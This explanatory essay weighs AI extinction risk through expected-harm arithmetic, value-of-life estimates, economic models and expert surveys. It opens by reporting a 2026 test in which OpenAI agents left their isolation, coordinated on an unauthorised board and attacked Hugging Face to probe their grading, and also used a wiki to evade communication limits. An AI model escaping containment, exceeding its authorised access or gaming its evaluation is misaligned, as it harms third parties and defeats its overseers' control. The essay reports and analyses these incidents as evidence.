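In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these agents were trying to find out how the test graded them. In other incidents, OpenAI agents under test used an old wiki to get round limits on communication, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

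The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan thinks the public has badly misunderstood the Hugging Face incident. He has argued that something like AGI may already exist, yet he ranks extinction by AI with an invasion by aliens. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' safety controls, which he considers reasonable in a test. He said the thousand agents were one program running a thousand times, each copy with its own problem to solve. In his view, the test environment failed and the agents did not "break out" of anything. He thinks talk of a breakout distracts from OpenAI's negligence.

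Kaplan is probably right about the negligence, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known control methods would have prevented the attack. But the lack of those controls only explains how the agents got out, not why they left and attacked somebody else's computers. It is also not very comforting that the agents were copies of one program, because copies are likely to share the same faults, so one bad tendency can appear in hundreds of places at once.

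The incident is good evidence that AI agents can go beyond what their developers have authorised. It fits Bengio's account, in which a system need not have human-like desires to take a harmful route to an ordinary goal, here doing well on a test. It takes that route because it helps achieve the goal. The agents also did this in the real world, not in a scenario researchers had invented to test a model's response.

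The test is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Seven hundred copies of one program in one badly built test are closer to a single observation than to seven hundred. The agents were assigned to carry out cyberattacks and had no safety controls, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a customer's agent would act when booking flights.

The incident is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to seek power over humanity as a whole, keep it, and defeat everyone who tried to stop them. The agents attacked a company to learn about a scoring system, and neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor Kaplan describes them as trying to take lasting control of anything. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the rogue agents were bad at hiding what they had done and still far from causing serious harm. They also think hacking is unusual, because an agent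 can do all of it by itself. To release a disease, an AI would need a laboratory and probably people to work in it.

It is harder to judge from this case whether people can reliably stop such systems. People did stop the agents, and the public reacted fiercely, which supports the continuity hypothesis. But the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A company that takes a week to notice that its software has attacked another firm doesn't have that software under close control, and it might take longer to notice an attack by agents that were better at hiding.

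### Sceptical claims that have aged badly

Some older arguments for not worrying no longer work.

- **AI does only what people tell it to do.** People started the July test, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The claim is true only in a sense that offers no protection.
- **Progress has stalled.** In July 2025 Brookings saw no sign in language models of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023. The acceleration METR later found at Anthropic makes this hard to maintain, as does the experience of Kapoor and Narayanan, who admit that progress in cybersecurity surprised them.
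- **Nobody can study the safety of AGI before it exists.** Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a researcher who compared this to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. AGI may not exist yet, but systems that escape their developers' control do, and so do methods that would have contained them.
- **Worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.** Brookings was still repeating this remark, attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, in 2025. The survey's answer is that companies are already spending enormous sums on the journey, and have given little thought to what anyone will breathe on arrival.

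Other sceptical claims still stand. Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that bigger versions of current systems would be enough for AGI, and they may still be right. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 reporting early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Models now get high scores on the industry's favourite tests, but this doesn't undermine AI Now's complaint that those tests measure only a narrow ability to answer questions with clear answers. No result from 2026 refutes Thorstad's objections to the theorem about power.

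### What would change people's minds

Kaplan can attribute any incident to negligence if the company was negligent. A test of his view would require a case in which a developer used the best known control methods, outside investigators confirmed this, and agents still escaped. Such a case should also worry Kapoor and Narayanan, but there would be stronger evidence against their continuity hypothesis if the first sign of a new danger were a disaster, or if investigators found that agents had been operating undetected for months.

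Thorstad should change his mind if agents trained in many different ways took access or money that their tasks didn't require and fought to keep it after the tasks were over. The evidence would be especially strong if they sacrificed things they had otherwise seemed to value, such as honesty or people's safety, to do so. Mueller is harder to persuade because his objection is partly conceptual. He would first have to name tasks he thinks no machine will ever do.

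People who think the risk is serious should become less worried if several generations of increasingly capable models stayed within their authorised limits even when testers gave them a chance to exceed those limits. The testers would need to make sure the models couldn't tell they were being tested. It would also be reassuring if researchers could look inside a model and reliably find bad goals that colleagues had secretly trained into it.

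A few years without incidents shouldn't much reassure people who believe the risk is serious, since a system that was good at hiding would also cause no visible incidents. But someone who treats incidents as evidence of danger, and their absence as evidence of concealment, can't learn anything from either. The experiment with an open exit avoids this problem because both sides can say beforehand what they expect. A public testing body could run it on every major new model and publish how often the agents leave.

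## Multiplying probability by consequence

Someone who doubts most of the argument for danger may still give it a small chance of being right, and a small chance of a very large loss can be worth paying to reduce. The starting point is the expected harm:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Expected harm is the sum of p × h over all possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability and h is its harm. Suppose AGI has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive and a 99% chance of killing nobody. The expected harm is then 82 million deaths. This figure allows a rough comparison with problems that kill people every year, but it isn't a prediction, because neither outcome involves 82 million deaths.

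### Paying for a smaller chance

A government that spends money on this risk gets only the part of the 82 million that its programme prevents:

net benefit = (fall in probability × harm) − cost

To subtract the cost, officials need to express the harm in money. They can postpone this step by dividing the cost by the expected number of deaths averted, as in the table for a $10 billion programme.

| Share of the risk removed | Chance of extinction afterwards | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
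|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.9% | 8.2 million | $1,220 |
| A hundredth | 0.99% | 820,000 | $12,200 |
| A thousandth | 0.999% | 82,000 | $122,000 |
| None | 1% | 0 | No deaths averted |

The expected harm before the programme is the same in every row, but the programme is a bargain in the first row and a waste of money in the last. So expected harm alone can't determine how much to spend. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk, the only spending worth doing would be on finding out how. AGI could have as large an expected harm as any other public problem and still deserve a smaller budget than a less harmful problem with a better remedy.

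### The value of a statistical life

Governments already weigh money against lives when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous junction or make power stations cleaner. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the monetary benefit they assign to preventing one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This isn't a judgement about what any particular person's life is worth.

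Economists estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or from their behavior, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At these values, a small reduction in a national risk is worth a great deal. Suppose a programme lowers every American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that averts 340,000 expected deaths, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each, or $10,000 per person. If the catastrophe would have come in ten years, discounting reduces the total to about $2.5 trillion at 3% a year, or $1.7 trillion at 7%.

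### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. The risk is substantial. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next 100 years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's average chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
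2. The US could pay for a good set of precautions for less than $400 billion over ten years. These include vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that looks for new pathogens in waterways and sewage, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance.
3. These precautions would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. Standard cost-benefit analysis values that reduction at more than $400 billion. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk falls by at least 0.055 points. For 330 million Americans, this comes to 181,500 expected deaths averted. At $7 million each they are worth $1.27 trillion, which falls to $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%.

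The programme therefore passes the test. Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life it saves, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose a low value of life and a high discount rate. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Some other official valuations give smaller benefits. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, a figure based on one that US health researchers often use, a reduction of 0.1 points is worth about $412 billion, which only just exceeds the programme's cost. At $50,000 a year, the programme would cost more than it is worth, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost.

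Premise 3 is the hardest to check. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, but it is a lot to expect from a programme that one country pays for. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about an eighteenth of the whole risk for the decade, and their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is more than a quarter of it.

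The AI part of the programme is easier to justify because it costs no more than $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that money is well spent if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI works out at about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to reduce that risk by only about one part in 700.

But Ord's 10% includes existential catastrophes that billions of people would survive. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the probability of mass death, so their estimate of the risk of death from AI may be too high even if Ord is right. They also accept that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away.

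The argument supports a larger budget, but not an unlimited one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. If a government then halves the other chance, the risk falls by only another quarter of a point, even if the second measure costs as much as the first. Shulman and Thornley use this example to explain why spending far more than cost-benefit analysis supports would probably add little safety.

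### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) looks at AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting their economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison mainly shows that a rich country can bear a cost of that size when people are frightened, since Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up.

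In his model, a typical person has an income y. She spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. After a danger period of several years, humanity either goes extinct or survives. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is her satisfaction from what she consumes during the danger period, V is the value of the life she can expect afterwards, and β discounts that value because it comes later. She should keep spending until another dollar would do her equal good either way. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, this happens when

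s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of her future life as a multiple of a year's consumption. An American life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the average yearly consumption of $56,000. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8% of her income.

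That is a rough lower estimate, because η and δ both change as spending rises. To get a fuller answer, Jones assumes that the risk responds to money like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and a measures how well the money works. In his main case, δ₀ is 1% and money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The danger period lasts ten years, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

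| Change to the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger period lasts 20 years | 10.2 |

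Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, lowering the assumed initial risk from 1% to 0.1% would be enough. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65% isn't the probability that a government should spend at least 1% of GDP.

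Jones arrives at large budgets even though he assumes that spending reduces the risk only slightly. In his main case, spending 1% of US GDP each year for ten years, or about $2.9 trillion, lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a $400 billion programme to lower risk by at least 0.1 points, which is more than twenty times as effective per dollar, though their programme also covers other threats. When Jones assumes that spending is more effective, his spending figure falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a government could remove most of the risk with less money.

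Nobody has measured the effect of safety spending on the risk of extinction, so both estimates are educated guesses. AI safety researchers also probably couldn't make good use of 15.8% of US GDP, or $4.6 trillion a year. In the formula, extra money always buys a little more safety, but in practice a government would soon run out of qualified people to hire. The results support spending much more than governments do now more strongly than they support any particular percentage.

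### From small risks to extinction

Both papers use a value of life that comes from risks of about 1 in 10,000, and one might object that it can't be scaled up to extinction. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, scaling up implies that they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance and $10 million to avoid certain death. But most people don't have $10 million, and even $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person in the US. Each extra dollar is harder to give up than the last, so people will pay less per unit of risk as the risk grows.

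This is a good objection to putting a price on extinction itself, but a government only has to price a change in the probability of extinction. In Shulman and Thornley's argument, each American's risk falls by 5.5 in 10,000, which is larger than the risks economists usually study, but not enormously so. Their programme would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years. Most people could afford that, and richer taxpayers could cover those who couldn't.

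For larger sums, Jones's model accounts for the objection by making it more painful to give up consumption as people have less of it. In his main case, a shortcut that ignores both this effect and the diminishing returns from safety spending gives a budget of 40% of GDP, while the full calculation gives 15.8%. Simple multiplication can therefore greatly exaggerate the budget, but the corrected budget is still large.

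Extinction also differs from a fatal accident in ways that wages and surveys don't capture. A roofer who demands extra pay for dangerous work is thinking about his own death, which his children and his town would survive. Many people would presumably pay more to prevent a disaster that also killed everyone they loved, so in this respect the standard value is more likely to be too low than too high. There is some precedent for adjusting it. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths.

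### The cost of slowing AI down

Policies that slow AI down cost money and also postpone whatever good AI would do. For example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would have cured cancer in 2032, the plan's harms would include the deaths of people who could have been cured in the meantime.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this price is very high for people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately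 has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what is morally acceptable. By the same calculation, it would be acceptable to carry out a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years.

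The launch of AGI can also be delayed, so Bostrom works out how long to wait if safety improves over time. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers could make rapid progress on safety once they had the system to study. He assumes this progress, and the case for moving quickly to the pause is much weaker without it. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

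About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Suppose AGI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, and a ten-year delay only if it lowered it by more than about 7.6 points. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% might be able to justify a ten-year delay, but someone who puts it at 1% could not.

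But AGI would not prevent every death immediately. Bostrom expects medicines from systems just short of AGI to take time because of clinical trials and worldwide distribution, and medicines from AGI would probably face some of the same obstacles. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths during the delay, the required reductions fall to 0.076 and 0.76 points. Governments could further reduce the deaths caused by a delay if they delayed only the most dangerous systems and let companies use safer ones for medical research.

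Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer each year but brings a 1% annual chance of extinction. How long they should run it depends on how much satisfaction they gain from extra consumption as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of killing them all. If satisfaction instead levels off towards a maximum, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. At an annual risk of 2%, they shouldn't run the AI at all in either case.

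Jones makes an exception for longer lives, which don't lose their appeal the way extra consumption does. His result also depends on who is choosing, because people on low incomes have more to gain from growth and might reasonably accept a larger risk than rich people would. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch. Not all older people would agree. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom mentions that he is 58 and worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances.

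All of this counts against pauses much more than against other safety measures. A government can fund alignment research or test models without delaying cures, unless it makes developers wait for the results.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out people who don't exist yet. They were central to his argument in the 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he assumed that most lives have positive value, that two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same regardless of when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

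On these assumptions, the loss from extinction is much greater than the loss of everyone alive. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills 100%. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilisation could continue for a very long time.

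Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives about 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He also gives far larger estimates that include space travel and digital minds.

The $10 billion programme in the earlier example, which removes a thousandth of a 1% risk, now saves 100 billion expected lives at ten cents each, instead of 82,000 at about $122,000 each. A ten-year delay takes up only a hundred-millionth of a billion years, so it would be worthwhile for any reduction in risk greater than a millionth of a percentage point, even if those ten years were worth nothing. Bostrom suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to help humanity as a whole maximise the chance of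 avoiding existential catastrophe.

People can reject this if they don't think it is a loss when someone never comes into existence. For them, extinction still means the death of 8.2 billion people, so the earlier calculations don't change. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges the rule of thumb even for people who care most about the far future, arguing that they have many other options that may be about as valuable as preventing extinction.

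Shulman and Thornley think the argument would justify more spending than voters in a democracy would accept. A government that accepted it would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They would rather count what citizens are willing to pay for the future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Jones also considers a modest version that adds one future generation the size of today's population. In his main case, this raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%, which is far smaller than the million-fold change in Bostrom's figures.

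The figure of 10¹⁶ lives also depends on humanity surviving for a billion years once it gets past the present danger. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind, including Bostrom's, are inflated. Bostrom calls a 10 to 20% risk of existential catastrophe this century fairly typical of estimates by people who study the question. If humanity also faced a 10% chance of extinction in every later century, it could expect to last about ten more centuries. With a billion people living in each, that is 10 billion future lives, roughly the number of people alive today and a millionth of Bostrom's figure. An estimate close to 10¹⁶ is plausible only if the risk is high now but later falls almost to zero and stays there.

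## Whether small and uncertain probabilities can carry the argument

Any calculation of expected harm needs a probability, and published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from zero to near certainty. Researchers produce these estimates by surveying people in the field, running forecasting tournaments, relying on their own judgement, or multiplying the chances of each step in an argument. The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods, but people also disagree widely when they answer the same question.

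### Surveys of AI researchers

In a recurring survey, AI Impacts asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 5% for the October 2023 round.

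The doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, because the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers. When AI Impacts combined its three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more, so the median could have dropped to the next popular number if a few of them had answered lower.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely human extinction or disempowerment was from any future AI advance, and asked others only about cases in which people had lost control of AI. The median answer was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one, even though the narrower one should have produced lower answers.

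AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the latest round, and only about 10% replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. On the other hand, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds people through academic publications and these companies now publish less.

Other surveys are mixed. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. These results are compatible, because a researcher could want a slowdown mainly to protect jobs, or give extinction a 10% chance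 and still worry more often about something else.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their agreement with the surveyed researchers adds almost no evidence, because the models probably learned the answer from the published surveys.

A lower threshold for catastrophe produces much higher estimates. The MIT survey described earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030 if nothing changed.

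### Forecasting tournaments

The largest tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute paid participants for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say, because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then. In 2026 it asked a different panel of experts a similar question and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The table shows the median chance each group gave to an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

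| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is close to the old superforecasters' estimate if AI progress is slow, and close to the old AI experts' estimate if it is rapid. This suggests that people disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. However, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a criticism of an earlier round, argues that the "slow" scenario is already nearly AGI. If so, the 2% estimate for slow progress isn't an estimate for a world in which AI stalls.

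Superforecasters don't seem complacent about AI in general. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. The two groups disagree much more about human extinction. The estimates that Mandel used, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts, came from the 2022 tournament.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

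*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intensive exercise that the institute then ran in April and May 2023. It chose 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates.

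Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100, with median estimates of 88% and 90%, which suggests that the dispute isn't mainly about the pace of progress. However, the sceptics thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group said 2045.

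The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One of the best tests the two groups found was whether METR or a similar body would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

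The gap looked wider because of how catastrophe was defined: extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' medians were 32% and 1%, which differ by a factor of about 30 rather than 170.

Participants' track records don't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since been resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. These results are a good reason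 to distrust superforecasters' expectations of slow progress. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about extinction.

The experts may not have been typical either. In comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers point out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that about half the experts dropped out.

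### Personal estimates and multiplied premises

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years. He has explained this as roughly a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity, multiplied by a 20% chance that people then lose control of their future. He warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

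Several AI researchers gave much higher figures in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gives more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, without a deadline in the interview cited.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

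At the other extreme, LeCun said in 2024 that the chance was below 0.01%. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Hinton, who called 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Carlsmith's 2021 calculation at least makes it possible to see where someone disagrees. He gave each premise of his argument a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

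- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI capable enough to be dangerous by 2070
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build it
- 40% that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using
- 65% that some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage
- 40% that they permanently disempower humanity
- 95% that this is an existential catastrophe.

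Multiplying these gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising every figure by ten percentage points (capping the last at 100%) gives about 13%, while lowering each by ten gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their confidence in one of these premises is 40% or 50%.

The number of steps also matters. Someone who gives each step a 60% chance gets 4.7% with six steps and 0.6% with ten, so an analyst can make a risk look small by dividing the argument into more steps. An analyst can also make the risk look large by listing things that must all go right for survival. If there are four, each with an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 59%. Breaking the argument into steps helps show where people disagree, but the product of the probabilities deserves little more trust than a direct guess.

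### Combining estimates

A minister who receives estimates of 10% and 0.01% might want to average them. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(10% + 0.01%) / 2 ≈ 5%

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together, is

√(0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.3%

If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, expected deaths are about 410 million using the arithmetic mean and 26 million using the geometric mean. The final medians in the 2023 exercise were 20% and 0.12%, which have an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.5%.

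The right average depends on why the forecasters disagree. If the minister thinks one adviser is right and the other is badly wrong, but can't tell which, she should use the arithmetic mean, because a 50% chance of facing a 10% risk alone adds 5 percentage points to her estimate. The geometric mean makes more sense if both advisers saw the same evidence and made errors that multiplied or divided the true figure by similar amounts.

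Each method of combining the estimates has a weakness. If 100 people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 0.6%, so one person raises the estimate sixfold. The geometric mean falls to zero if anyone answers zero, as Marc Andreessen has. The median avoids both problems, and in the 2022 tournament it was considerably more accurate than the typical individual on short-term questions. But in a group split into two camps, the median can jump from 0.12% to 20% when one person changes sides.

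Any single number used to summarize expert opinion depends partly on how the opinions were combined. Officials would do better to look at the whole range of estimates and ask which policies are worth their cost across that range.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. Insurers can justify forecasts of car accidents by counting past accidents, and astronomers can justify forecasts of asteroid impacts with physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, and there is no theory for calculating its probability. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting numbers only express feelings.

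Skill at forecasting rare events is hard to measure, even in people with a good record on ordinary questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that none happens. If her estimates had been correct, that chance would still have been 37%. So even after 100 questions, it would be hard to tell whether she exaggerates risks by a factor of ten.

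People also give very different answers depending on how they are asked. In a public survey connected to the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds with different examples to guide them. An institute staff member thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

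This is a strong objection to policies that depend on an exact figure. Someone who accepts a ten-year pause at a 20% risk but not at 1% is relying on a distinction that no current method can make reliably. But the objection doesn't show that the risk is small, and a government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is in practice treating it as zero.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price similarly replies that officials often have to act on rough probabilities that experts dispute, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. There had been too few launches to settle the matter statistically, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch.

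Officials can sometimes avoid choosing a probability of catastrophe by working out how effective a policy would need to be to be worthwhile. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a $10 billion AI programme is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe in the next decade by 0.0015 percentage points. If the worried group's 20% by 2100 is spread evenly over time, the programme has to remove about 1/1,900 of the decade's risk. On the sceptics' 0.12%, it has to remove about a tenth, which is a lot to expect, but a $1 billion programme would need to remove only about a hundredth. Most of the disagreement between the two groups therefore affects whether large programmes are worthwhile, but not small ones.

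### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

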